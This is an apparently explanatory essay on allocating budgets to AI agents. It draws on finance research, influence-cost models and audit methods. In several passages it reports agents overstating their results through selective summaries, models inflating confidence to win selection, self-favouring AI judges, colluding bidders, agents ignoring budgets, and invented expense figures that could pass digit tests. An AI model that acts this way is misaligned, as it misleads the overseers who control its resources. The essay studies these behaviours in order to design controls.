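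One possible bias is a preference for text written by AI. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between descriptions of the same kind of item written by people and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and mostly favoured the AI-written descriptions of products and research papers. If current models do the same, a request drafted by an agent would have an advantage over one written by staff, regardless of which project was better. The models in the study are several generations old, so the result needs retesting before anyone relies on it.

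Researchers have also reported that models prefer their own answers to those of other models, but much of this preference may have another cause. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out that a model judging answers to a question it got wrong may be unable to recognise the right one, so it may be guessing when it votes for its own. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from a different model. If the judge voted for that answer just as often, it wasn't favouring itself.

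Roytburg and colleagues used this comparison to recheck four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some bias remained, and it varied widely between models and tasks. On one reading test, Llama 3.1 8B was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's. On a set of open-ended requests, Gemma 2 9B was still about 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own.

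*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models are lenient when they judge their own earlier output. This is another reason not to let an agent grade the results that will decide its own budget.

Overstating results out of uncertainty is less sinister than doing so out of vanity, but it can cost the company just as much. An agent is most likely to misjudge its work on the tasks it found hardest, which are also the ones it is most likely to have failed. Suppose the agent in the earlier example reports on all 40 tasks but mistakes 10 of its 30 failures for successes worth $5,000 each. It will report an average saving of $2,500, the same as in the selective summary.

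## Rules that make allocation harder to steer

An allocator who can't check every claim in a request can still change the rules for making, approving and paying for requests. Companies did this with human managers long before they had AI agents. For *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (2024), Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes surveyed finance chiefs about how they allocate capital. They mailed the questionnaire in April 2010 to 992 Western European companies with more than one line of business, and 115 finance chiefs replied. The answers were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't compare them with the companies' accounts.

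### What finance chiefs do about biased plans

Most of the finance chiefs (71%) agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and 56% agreed that these managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. About half said that the forecasts in investment proposals are too high. Only 11% thought their managers would work harder running independent companies, so they were much less worried about idleness than about lobbying.

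Headquarters nevertheless approved 78% of the proposals it received, and it never saw many others because nearly all the companies required central approval only above a certain size, with a median threshold of €500,000. On average, 39% of a year's capital spending needed no explicit approval from headquarters. The share was 44% where finance chiefs reported milder conflicts with division managers and 32% where they reported more serious ones. Hoang and colleagues see a trade-off in letting local managers spend without approval, because the managers can use what they know without having to explain it, but they can also expand their divisions for their own benefit.

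The support agent in the earlier example costs $172,800 a year if it needs six calls per reply and $259,200 if it needs nine. Both sums are below the median threshold, so headquarters might never review the difference. At smaller companies, where the median threshold was €100,000, headquarters would review both. Token bills may follow different rules, because the survey asked about capital spending and many companies treat software usage as a running cost.

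The finance chiefs also rated ways to get truthful forecasts from their managers. The table shows the share who called each one very or highly important.

| Practice | All companies | Milder conflicts | More serious conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie managers' pay to company results | 73% | 62% | 84% |
| Require figures that headquarters can verify | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Set hurdle rates above the true cost of capital | 53% | 62% | 44% |
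| Audit investments afterwards | 44% | 41% | 47% |
| Guarantee each division a minimum budget | 33% | 28% | 37% |
| Rely more on outside industry information | 24% | 22% | 26% |
| Rotate managers between divisions | 13% | 12% | 16% |

Only the differences in pay and hurdle rates between the last two columns are statistically significant, and the difference in hurdle rates is only weakly significant. The ratings also measure what executives consider important, which may differ from what works.

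Headquarters' own judgement mattered even more. When rating what guides their allocation decisions, 83% of the finance chiefs gave high importance to top management's strategic information and 79% to its view of the managers' abilities, compared with 70% for the most popular financial measure. A chief executive who has worked with a manager for ten years knows how far to discount her forecasts. Such judgement is harder to apply to an agent, because the model behind it may change twice in a year.

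### Hard caps

A hard cap is the easiest of these controls to apply to an agent. A program between the agent and the supplier counts tokens and blocks further calls once the agent reaches its limit. The cap works even if the agent is dishonest or ignores its budget, and the agents in the Ramp study ignored theirs.

Some companies still have no such program. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reported that 21% of 107 companies surveyed by the technology news site VentureBeat relied entirely on reading records after the agents had spent the money. Another 30% used caps or throttling built into their AI platforms, 25% had built their own gateways to intercept agents, and about a quarter sent work to cheaper models. Even if VentureBeat had picked the companies at random, the sample is so small that the true figure for the first group could be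 between about 13% and 29%. The headline may also understate the problem, because sending work to a cheaper model slows spending without stopping it. But the answers add up to about 100%, so each company probably named only its main method, and some may also have had a cap.

Caps stop useful work as well as waste. If the cap were set at exactly the support agent's expected monthly cost, the agent would reach it before the month ended about half the time, so the cap should include the small reserve worked out earlier.

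A cap also can't correct a level that the agent helped to inflate, and the people who control the cap can be persuaded to raise it. If a manager agrees to 10% more each quarter because the agent keeps reaching its limit, the cap rises by 46% in a year. The company could make every increase expire after a quarter unless someone justifies it again.

The scope of the cap matters too. Uber's $1,500 monthly limit applies to each coding tool, so an engineer with three tools could spend $4,500 a month.

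### Approval without the requester's account

A company can assign budget approval to someone who doesn't read anything the requester wrote. The approver might instead use the supplier's bills, the cost of similar agents, and staff records of how many of the agent's drafts they rewrote. An agent then gains nothing by writing persuasively or leaving out its failures.

*Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* offers some theoretical support for limiting who may report. In its model, parties who want to sway a decision must pay a cost to report what they know. They typically hold something back, and the decision-maker can sometimes get a better result by barring one of them from reporting. But agents reduce the cost of reporting. If rival departments can rebut each other's claims at almost no cost, letting them all report may work better than barring one.

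Keeping the requester's account of a request from approvers protects them from bad advice but doesn't make them better at reading the records. Without advice, GPT-5.4 Mini did little better than a coin toss at approving budgets. By Ramp's figures, a colleague's advice would make it more accurate only if the advice were right more than about 54% of the time.

A neutral approver can still be a target for lobbying. In *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, an earlier version of the paper behind the lobbying formula, Powell (2012) considers giving a decision to an unbiased but uninformed person at headquarters. That person may decide well but attract a lot of lobbying, because people who know little beforehand give more weight to the evidence they receive. A neutral finance analyst who takes calls from every department could end up in this position.

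Separation also fails if the agent produces the records the approver uses. For example, if the approver counts resolved customer complaints but the support agent decides when to mark a complaint as resolved, the approver is relying on the agent's own report. The number of drafts that staff rewrite is a better measure, because someone other than the agent decides when a draft needs rewriting.

The approver loses some honest information as well. For example, the support department may be the only one that knows a product launch in May will double its messages. The company can let the department submit such facts on a form, with a link to the launch plan but no space for arguments. These facts are similar to the verifiable figures that 69% of the finance chiefs considered important.

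### Fixed rules and closed channels

A company can also adopt a stricter rule and stop hearing from anyone about a decision. In Powell's model, managers can run an open-door policy, which gives them evidence but lets lobbyists influence it, or a closed-door policy, which gives them no new evidence. They might close the door by filling their schedules, limiting meetings or cutting the staff who gather information. Nobody then has a reason to lobby, but the managers must decide from what they already believe.

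Reduced to one decision and one lobbyist, the model favours closing the door if:

½ × (α × Δ × φ)² > ½ × (α + δ) × φ × V

The left side is what the lobbyist loses by putting in effort. As in the earlier formula, α is how much the lobbyist cares, Δ is how far apart the two sides' preferred decisions are, and φ is the weight the decision-maker gives to the evidence. The right side is what both lose when the decision-maker decides without the evidence. It depends on δ, how much the decision-maker cares, and V, the variance that measures her initial uncertainty.

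If α and δ are both 1, Δ is 2 and φ is ½, lobbying costs 0.5 and the evidence is worth 0.5 × V. Closing the door is then worthwhile if V is below 1. Doing so suits decisions the committee already understands, such as renewing an agent whose costs it has followed for two years. New projects attract more lobbying, but a committee that knows little about them also has more to learn from the evidence, and in this model the added value of the evidence outweighs the added lobbying.

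If persuasion costs a lobbyist one ninth as much, the lobbyist spends nine times as much on it overall. The left side then rises to 4.5, so the door should stay closed whenever V is below 9. Powell's model counts only the wasted effort, so the case for closing the door is stronger if agents also mislead decision-makers.

Committees can also replace requests with a formula. The support agent might receive 36 cents for each customer message, which gives it $14,400 for 40,000 messages a month and $18,000 for 50,000. Nobody has to write a proposal, so a persuasive one can't win more budget. But the formula gives the agent too little if customers start asking harder questions. It also gives the agent more money when its vague replies prompt customers to write again. If 5% of its replies to 40,000 messages each prompted one more message, it would receive another $720 a month. Paying per customer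 instead of per message would remove this reward.

It's hard to tell whether rigid rules help by comparing companies that use them with companies that don't. Research that Powell cites found that companies with apparently bad management practices perform worse. Powell suggests that companies with the most internal disagreement would perform worse anyway, and also most need rigid rules, which can look like bad management. If he's right, forcing these companies to drop the rules would make them perform even worse, unless their managers had chosen the rules by mistake.

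Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity*, apply the same thinking to the company's boundaries, which they treat as something managers can redesign. Instead of running a support agent, a company could buy finished replies from a supplier at a fixed price each. The supplier would then pay for any needless calls. It would still have reasons to lobby over the price and the quality standard, as businesses that depend on each other often do.

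### Hurdle rates and rationing

Companies can also counter inflated forecasts by demanding a higher return than they need. Large companies in the survey valued this more than small ones did (65% against 36%). Hoang and colleagues suggest that applying one simple rule costs a complex organisation less than judging each case separately.

A higher hurdle rate corrects for exaggeration only if everyone exaggerates by about the same amount. Suppose capital costs 10% and headquarters sets the hurdle at 15%. An honest department that expects a 14% return loses a good project, while an agent that expects 11% and reports 16% gets funded. If some departments use agents to write forecasts and others don't, exaggeration may vary more between departments than it used to, and the departments that lose funding because of the higher hurdle would mostly be the honest ones.

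The fixed grant in Antle and Eppen's example is harder to steer, though some worthwhile projects are lost. For the support agent, the grant could be an offer of 36 cents per reply, which the department can accept or decline but can't change through its forecasts.

Hurdle rates also work poorly when supply is fixed, because a company that publishes one is promising to fund everything that clears it. At companies with enough capital, 45% of finance chiefs rated hurdle rates highly as a guide to allocation, compared with only 20% at companies short of capital. A company with a reserved block of processors has the same problem, because it would have to keep changing the hurdle until the approved requests fit.

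About a quarter of the companies (26%) rationed capital more directly, by limiting a division's investment to the cash it generated. This limit was more common where conflicts were serious (41%) than where they were mild (18%). The equivalent for an agent would be a budget no larger than the savings it produced in the previous quarter.

This would stop a failing agent from being funded by the success of others. But it would also deprive new projects of funding, since they have no savings yet, and prevent headquarters from moving money to the best opportunities, which 84% of finance chiefs in the same survey said they did at least sometimes. The agent or its sponsor would also have a new reason to overstate the hours saved, so someone independent would have to count them.

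### Pay tied to company results

The finance chiefs' favourite remedy was to pay division managers partly based on the whole company's results. In theory, a manager paid this way earns less when her department wastes money.

A department head's share of the loss is usually tiny. If her bonus is 0.1% of company profit, the $3,600 a month that the agent captured in the earlier example costs her $3.60 a month. A bigger operation that improves her chance of promotion is worth far more to her. The incentive weakens further as more managers share the credit for the same profit, which may be why finance chiefs at companies with many lines of business rated this kind of pay less highly (66% against 78%).

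A larger share would give the department head a stronger reason to be honest, but it would also make her pay depend on many things she can't control. The agent doesn't receive the bonus, so if it overrates its own drafts, the bonus can at most encourage her to check them.

Some companies instead tie more of a manager's pay to performance when she claims better prospects. In the survey, 17% of finance chiefs rated this practice important. A company could offer a sponsor a similar choice between a small agent budget with few conditions and a large one that shrinks if the promised savings don't appear. A sponsor who knew the forecast was inflated should prefer the small budget.

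### Charging for reserved compute

Charging for requests makes the requester pay for exaggeration even if headquarters doesn't detect it. Suppose a department must reserve processor time before it knows how much it will need. Each unit it reserves costs 1, whether or not it uses the unit, and each unit it uses beyond its reservation costs 4.

Reserving another unit costs 1 for certain and saves 4 if the department turns out to need it. The department should therefore keep adding units until the chance of needing the next one is one in four:

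4 × P(need > request) = 1

The best request is the 75th percentile of the department's expected need. The earlier reserve formula gives the same answer, because an unused unit wastes 1, a missing unit costs an extra 3, and 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the need is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100 units, the best request is 80.

| Units requested | Reservation charge | Expected overrun charge | Total charge | Expected unused units |
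|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 90 | 130 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| 80 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 120 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |

If reservations are free, the department pays only for overruns, and any request of 100 or more brings that charge to zero. The department has no reason to stop at 100, and if it requested 120, an average of 60 units would go unused.

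The department's private information now benefits the company. If a trial shows that the department will need between 20 and 60 units, its best request falls to 50. Headquarters doesn't have to know about the trial or see the results, because the department saves money by acting on them.

Charges discourage large exaggerations much more than small ones. In this example, a request that is d units away from the best one costs an extra d² / 40, if the request is between 20 and 100. Asking for 100 instead of 80 costs 10, but asking for 85 costs only about 0.6. A department that padded every request by a few units would hardly notice the charge.

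The prices also have to match the company's real costs. If headquarters sets the overrun charge at 9 when emergency capacity costs only 4, the department's best request rises to 91. The department is then responding sensibly to a bad price, not padding its request. If an overrun costs no more than a reservation, no department has a reason to reserve more than the minimum it is sure to need.

A department that expects to pay for 80 units will ask headquarters for a budget large enough to cover them. If headquarters grants whatever the department needs for its charges, the department pays nothing for exaggerating and lobbies the finance committee instead of the compute committee.

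### Who values the money left over

The main objection is that charges work only on someone who values the money left over. A department head can use savings to hire someone. An agent that has no use for savings will treat any reservation as free and request 100 units or more to finish its task. Telling the agent that spending matters may not be enough, as the Ramp study found.

Charging for compute fails to restrain an agent that benefits from compute, directly or through its task, and doesn't care what it costs. A charge also won't restrain an agent that values neither money nor compute, but that agent has no reason of its own to pad its request.

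The simplest answer is to charge the sponsor's department and let it keep its savings. If unspent money goes back to headquarters at year-end, the department may as well spend it. Suppose the department head also values a larger agent budget for its own sake, at 0.2 per unit reserved. If the department pays all the charges and keeps all the savings, each reserved unit effectively costs it 0.8, and its best request is 84. If it pays only half, its best request is 88. If it pays a fifth or less, reserving is effectively free again, and its best request is at least 100.

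The sponsor must also pay attention. A department head who signs whatever her agent proposes does no more to limit the request than the agent does. A charge gives her a reason to ask why it requested 100 units.

Developers could instead make an agent value the money. In the bidding game described earlier, the agents that Yao and colleagues tested responded to a price, but the instructions had made money matter to them by subtracting each bid from the agent's payoff. When the instructions left the number of rounds unclear, bidding became unstable and depended heavily on the model.

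The game also shows how charges can stop reflecting demand. When the two agents cooperated to lower their bids, the total price of the resource dropped by 70% in one round, although it was worth as much to them as before. A headquarters that treated the price as a measure of demand would have concluded that it needed fewer processors.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a contract that would give an agent an incentive to use the right number of tokens. A client sees the quality of the agent's work but not which model it used or how many tokens it spent. Payment per token rewards an agent for overthinking simple problems. Under the contract, the agent receives a share of the value it produces and pays for its own tokens.

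They assume that quality improves quickly at first and then levels off. An agent that maximises its profit will then use:

tokens = (1 / k) × ln(α × M × k / c)

Here M is the value of a perfect result, k is how quickly extra tokens improve the result, c is the price of a token and α is now the agent's share. If α × M × k is less than c, the agent does no work.

Suppose a perfect customer reply is worth $2.40 and each further 40,000 tokens close 63% of the remaining gap to perfection. At $3 per million tokens, an agent credited with the reply's full value would use about 120,000 tokens, or six calls. Three more calls would cost 18 cents and add only 9 cents of value, so the agent would stop at six. If it were credited with half the value, it would use about 92,000 tokens.

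Giving the agent the full share is best for both sides together, but the client then keeps nothing unless the agent pays a fee in advance. A client that can't charge such a fee does best to offer about 22% here, and the agent then uses only half as many tokens as it should. A headquarters that owns the agent avoids this problem because the agent's share is just a bookkeeping entry, so headquarters can credit the agent with the full value at no cost. Headquarters still has to measure that value without relying on the agent.

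In the main experiments, the agents were simple learning programs that try different options and come to favour the most profitable. They usually switched to a more expensive model at shares within 10 to 15% of those predicted. These programs are designed to seek profit, so the results don't answer the objection.

In a smaller test, Sreenivas and Larson told three language models to maximise profit, showed them their last 20 results, and had them choose a model and a token budget for mathematics problems. All three chose the better model more often as their share rose, but they spent fewer tokens than would have been best. Instructions to value money can therefore affect what a language model spends without making its spending optimal. These models may have responded more to costs than Ramp's agent did because their only task was to set a budget, while Ramp's agent had a bug to fix.

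### Rewarding agents for truthful claims

An agent might also get a budget by overstating how useful it will be. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rules meant to make such claims truthful. Six agents each find material for a query and state the probability that it is relevant. The system uses the two contributions with the highest stated probabilities.

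The researchers first fixed the contributions and asked the models to state their confidence again under different payoffs. When the models were rewarded only for being selected, their stated confidence rose by an average of 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of eligible agents claimed enough confidence to cross the cutoff. This is some of the clearest evidence that language models exaggerate when a resource depends on their claims. But the models were told what selection was worth, so the result doesn't show that they would seek more resources unprompted.

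A common remedy is to score forecasts against results. Let r be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the material turns out to be relevant and 0 if it doesn't:

score = 1 − (r − y)²

If an agent's only reward is its score, it does best by reporting its confidence honestly, because overstating it by d lowers the expected score by d². But if the top two agents are also selected, exaggeration can be worthwhile. Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.6, must claim 0.7 to be selected, and values selection at 0.04. Exaggerating lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so it comes out 0.03 ahead. In the experiment, 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff under this kind of scoring.

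One fix is to charge selected agents exactly what selection is worth to them, so that being selected brings no net gain and only the score matters. Zhou and colleagues call this compensated scoring and credit the idea to earlier work on human experts.

The paper's own rule, audited pivot scoring, adds a charge for displacing another agent and a credit for results. Suppose three agents with chances of success of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 compete for two places, and the weakest claims 0.75. It displaces the agent with 0.7, so it is charged 0.7. Its expected credit is only 0.6, so it ends up 0.1 worse off, in addition to the 0.0225 it loses in its score for overstating its chance. The extra penalty applies only when a false claim changes who gets a place.

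To save money, the system checks only a random sample of results and scales up the payments tied to them. If it checks one in ten, those payments are ten times as large. Average rewards stay the same, but individual rewards become much less predictable. In the two test settings, their variance was about 15 and 30 times as high as with full checking. The system must also check contributions it didn't select. This is easy for a document but expensive for a budget request, because headquarters would sometimes have to fund a rejected project to find out how it would have done.

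The researchers then gave the agents a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible claim and let them choose. Under ordinary scoring, 75.3% crossed the cutoff, more than without the tool, which suggests that better calculation helps agents exploit a flawed rule. The figure fell to 2.1% under compensated scoring and 0.8% under audited pivot scoring. The simpler compensated rule picked the right two agents more often, in 92.5% of queries compared with 85.5%, so the additional charge didn't clearly help when language models made the final choice. The charge did help in simulations where a program chose each claim using slightly inaccurate payoff estimates, reducing mistaken selections from 18.6% to 11.2%.

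Both repairs depend on knowing what selection is worth to the agent. When the researchers' estimate of this value was off by 5%, audited pivot scoring produced exactly the right selection in only 46.5% of simulated cases, and compensated scoring in about 15%. A finance team would struggle to be even that accurate, because the value of a larger agent budget can include a sponsor's chance of promotion, and the rule doesn't cover benefits outside the system's control. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that agents consider only the current round and don't collude, but companies set budgets every quarter, and agents can learn to cooperate, as they did in the bidding game.

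## Detecting steered allocations

Preventive rules leave gaps, so a company may also want to check past decisions for signs that an agent steered them. It can't observe what an informed, independent allocator would have granted, or what the real allocator would have granted without the agent's influence. It has to estimate these amounts or look for traces left by false figures.

### Why most alarms are false

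Suppose agents steered 2% of a company's 1,000 requests, and a test catches 80% of the steered requests but wrongly flags 5% of the others:

true alarms = 1,000 × 2% × 80% = 16

false alarms = 1,000 × 98% × 5% = 49

Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged requests were steered, and the test missed four other steered requests. A finance team that cut every flagged budget would penalize about three honest requesters for each steered request it caught, so a flag justifies little more than reading the files.

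The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents steered 2% of requests. That figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. If agents steered 20% of requests, the same test would raise 160 true alarms and 40 false ones.

A second test with the same error rates would cut the 65 flagged requests to about 13 steered and two or three honest ones. But this works only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both use records from the same agent.

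### Comparing plans with outcomes

Finance can start by comparing each requester's forecasts with what the requester later spent, since it already has both figures. One request provides little evidence of padding. If honest forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 36%, the average error over n requests has a standard error of 36% / √n. Padding of 20% reaches twice the standard error only after 13 requests, which is more than three years of quarterly budgets. By then, the company has probably changed the model behind the agent. Finance can get an answer sooner by pooling requests from every department that uses the same agent, and by having the agent forecast its rivals' costs as well as its own.

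The comparison misses a padded budget that the agent then spends. It also misses deviations too small to attract attention. In 2019, Gilles Hilary, Mark Ma and Wenjia Yan reported evidence that skilled managers take advantage of this. They collected capital budgets from companies' annual reports and compared them with actual investment (*Opening the Black Box of Companies' Capital Investment Process*, CLS Blue Sky Blog).

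Companies that invested far too much or too little replaced their chief executives more often, and the managers earned no more. Moderate deviations from the budget raised managers' pay without raising turnover, though they cost the companies about as much as massive ones. More skilled managers were more likely to deviate moderately, but no more likely to deviate massively. Hilary and colleagues conclude that skilled managers find the deviation that pays them best while boards fail to notice. They infer this from pay and turnover, so some boards may have noticed and not minded.

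Independent boards improved companies' budgets but not how closely companies followed them, while good accounting did improve the spending stage. A committee that examines requests carefully but doesn't check the spending afterward may have the same weakness. If finance investigates only overruns above 10%, an agent that can read the policy can overspend by up to 10% without triggering an investigation. Finance could also investigate a few smaller deviations at random.

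### Checking promised returns

A company can also check whether a project delivered the savings it promised, but honest projects will often fall short too, because the ones chosen for funding tend to be those with overly optimistic forecasts. Suppose 90 projects are each worth $100,000, and their honest forecasts are split equally among $80,000, $100,000 and $120,000. If headquarters funds the 30 with the highest forecasts, all 30 will fall $20,000 short, although nobody exaggerated. Finance should therefore compare a requester's shortfall with those of other approved projects rather than with zero.

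It should also decide how to measure success before granting the money. Medical researchers have to name their outcomes in advance, but they don't always keep to them. A project that examined 67 trials in five leading journals found that researchers had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Similarly, a sponsor whose agent saved few hours could report the number of messages it handled instead.

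Checking the returns on funded projects won't reveal that an agent's summary left out a cheaper alternative, because the company has no results for an alternative it never funded.

### Who gains from unplanned money

When money or compute becomes available unexpectedly, requesters have little time to prepare a formal case, so informal influence may matter more. The study of one conglomerate looked at such windfalls and found that powerful managers gained most from them. A company could create similar windfalls by holding back some compute and releasing it on random dates.

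Suppose five equally deserving teams compete for eight such releases, and one team gets the largest share at least five times. The chance that a particular team would do this by luck is about 1%. But the company would have been suspicious of any team that did, and the chance that at least one of the five would is about 5%.

The test requires deciding which teams are equally deserving, which is difficult. A team with a long queue should get more of the spare compute, but an agent that reports its own queue can overstate its length. The test also misses an agent that influences only the regular budget.

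### Deciding again without the agent's text

A more direct test is to have a second allocator make the same decision from the raw records, without seeing anything the agent wrote. The difference between the two grants is a rough estimate of how much the agent's text added. Because two competent people would disagree anyway, the company also needs to run the test on similar requests that staff wrote. If second allocators grant $1,500 less than the first on agents' requests and $300 less on staff requests, the agents' text added about $1,200.

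That sum isn't necessarily capture, because the text may have contained useful facts that the records lacked, such as a product launch in May. The second allocator may also read the records badly, as most of the models in the Ramp study did.

Experience in science suggests that raw records can reveal a lot. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 articles with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 of them immediately, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. These articles were already under suspicion, so the figures don't show how common such problems are. Some authors may have had innocent reasons for withdrawing.

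*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials and found false data in 44% of them. A method that looks only at summary statistics flagged about 1.6% of unretracted trials in a much larger collection. The two sets of trials differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that checking individual records catches more false data than checking summaries.

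### Withdrawing the agent at random

A company can measure what an agent is worth by withdrawing it from randomly chosen teams and comparing their results with those of the teams that keep it. Without random selection, managers would withdraw it from the teams that need it least.

Such an experiment gives only a rough answer unless many teams take part. Suppose monthly savings vary between teams with a standard deviation of $10,000, and 10 of 20 teams lose the agent. The standard error of the difference is:

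$10,000 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ $4,500

Withdrawing the agent gives an estimate precise enough to confirm that it saves about $30,000 a month, but not to detect $3,600 of capture. Withdrawal also measures dependence as well as value. If the staff who did the work before the agent have left, the team's results will collapse without it, even if the company could have hired a cheaper replacement two years earlier.

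To measure the agent's influence, the company should randomly assign some requests to staff to write, while the agent keeps doing the rest of its work. The difference between the average grants for agent-written and staff-written requests estimates how much the agent's writing adds, provided the agent doesn't influence the allocator in other ways, such as by answering questions in chat.

### Leading digits and falsified figures

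Digit tests look for invented numbers. In many financial records, low first digits are more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d:

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1% of numbers should begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. A sum that begins with 1 may have to double before it begins with 2, but one that begins with 8 has to grow by at most about 12% before it begins with 9.

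El Mouaaouy and Riepe (2018), in *Benford and the Internal Capital Market*, proposed applying Benford's law to companies' internal allocations and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used it to distinguish allocations that people shaped from those set by fixed decision rules, and illustrated the method with a case study. A departure from the law suggests that a manager intervened, but doesn't show that the intervention was harmful, since headquarters also intervenes when it moves money to the best projects. The test may also miss an agent that inflates the usage figures fed into a budget formula, because the formula still sets the budget.

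Benford's law doesn't fit every set of numbers. If most agent budgets are between $10,000 and $30,000, most will begin with 1 or 2, whoever set them. Forecasts also fit it poorly, because people round them. *Do Analysts’ EPS Forecasts Obey Benford’s Law?* (2022) makes this point about company earnings forecasts. Digit tests should work better on detailed spending records than on budget requests.

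In *Detecting Corruption*, Ensminger and Leder-Luis (2025) applied ten digit tests to reports from a World Bank aid project in 11 districts of Kenya. Taken together, the first digits of 4,339 spending entries didn't differ significantly from Benford's law, but seven districts failed when tested separately. Different people's habits can cancel out in a large sample. Officials may also have left the first digit alone to avoid notice.

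The later digits looked much worse, with too many 2s and 8s and too few 1s and 9s, a pattern that also appears when people estimate their ages in African censuses. High digits were too common in the ten-thousands place, where each extra unit was worth about $150, and less common in places worth little. Ensminger and Leder-Luis see this as a possible sign that officials padded the valuable digits and used the others to make the totals look ordinary. One report listed the same cost, 245,392 shillings, for three training courses.

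The World Bank had separately spent two years auditing the project, so the researchers could compare results in five districts.

| District | Digit tests failed, out of 10 | Transactions the auditors found suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Wajir | 7 | 75% |
| Isiolo | 6 | 74% |
| Samburu | 6 | 68% |
| Garissa | 6 | 62% |
| Tana River | 3 | 44% |

The two rankings agree closely, but they cover only five districts. None of the five was clean, so the comparison can't show how often the tests would flag an honest district. In a company where perhaps 2% of requests are steered, even a low rate of false alarms could mean that most flagged requests are honest. Results can also depend on which version of a test is used. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford's Law*, one version of a common test flagged data with known problems and another did not.

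### Whether the tests work on machine-written numbers

The Kenyan tests rely partly on human habits, and language models have different ones. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated how likely 18 families of open models were to choose each number when asked for a random one. Models trained to follow instructions almost never chose multiples of 10 or the ends of the range. Between 1 and 100, they were typically about twice as likely to choose an odd number as an even one, whereas the Kenyan officials favoured 2 and 8.

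Models' habits also change with the task. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), 89–100% of the percentages that models chose when giving investment advice were multiples of 5. With web search, the share fell to 63–69% for the GPT-5.4 family. An auditor who learned one model's habits on one task might have to relearn them after an upgrade.

Costs invented by a language model could pass a first-digit test, which checks whether figures follow Benford's law, under which smaller first digits are more common. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that digits in a large collection of training text closely follow this law, and that open models produce too many small digits. When one of the models, Mistral-7B, got a calculation wrong, the first wrong digit followed a similar pattern. The paper tested arithmetic, not false accounts, so it doesn't show whether models invent costs in the same way.

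How easily invented expenses can be detected may depend more on how an agent produces the numbers than on which model it uses. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of separate calls asking for a random number from 1 to 100, but closely matched given proportions when asked for a whole list. An agent that invents expenses one at a time might therefore repeat the same few amounts, which a search for duplicates could find, while an agent that writes a whole ledger at once might not. The lists in that experiment used at most five options, so they were much simpler than a ledger.

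An agent that can run code can generate figures with a program instead of choosing the digits itself. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models with a code tool used a random-number function when asked to sample. A short program can also produce figures that follow Benford's law in every digit.

In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) designed tests to catch people who imitate Benford's law by copying the expected first digits and making up the rest. On customs data, some suspicious traders passed the first-digit test but failed the new ones, though Barabesi and colleagues don't claim that this proves fraud. The new tests might not catch a program that matches the law in every digit.

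Auditors could instead check whether unusually large costs are missing from an agent's records. Luxembourg School of Business' *Can AI Invent Realistic Data* (2026) warns that datasets written by language models can look reasonable but understate rare, large values. Agents sometimes use 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another on the same software bug, so a long cost record with no expensive runs would be worth investigating.

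Ensminger and Leder-Luis doubt that fraudsters could easily beat digit tests, because many people would have to coordinate their figures and forge matching receipts, cashbooks and vehicle logs. This is less of an obstacle if one agent writes all these records. In *expenses fraud how to spot an ai generated receipt*, the accountancy body ICAEW already warns of convincing AI-made receipts, invoices and bank statements.

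Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* cites figures from the expense-software company AppZen showing that AI tools made 70.8% of the fake receipts the company detected by mid-May 2026, up from none in March 2025. AppZen says fake receipts are still a tiny share of all receipts, and that people keep these claims small enough to avoid review. The cases involve employees using AI to cheat, not agents seeking budgets.

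No known study has tested digit analysis on budget figures that an agent invented. Even a perfect digit test would miss a selective summary whose figures are all true.

### How many audits deter exaggeration

Audits can prevent some exaggeration if requesters expect them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how an organisation should audit people who claim benefits or credit. Its "agents" are any self-interested claimants, and the paper doesn't test AI agents. In the paper's model, each claimant has a true type, such as low or high need, and receives the payment for the type they report. An audit always reveals a false report, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

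A false claim to be type k is worth:

payment(k) − chance of audit(k) × penalty(k)

In one of the paper's examples, low types receive 1, high types receive 2, and the penalty for falsely claiming to be high is 4. If the chance of an audit is p, a low type gains by lying when 2 − 4p is more than 1. Everyone therefore claims to be high if p is below 1/4 and tells the truth if p is above 1/4.

With a fixed number of audits, the chance of being audited falls as more people make the highest claim. Das and colleagues derive this threshold for n claimants:

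audits = n × (highest payment − second-highest payment) / penalty for falsely claiming the highest

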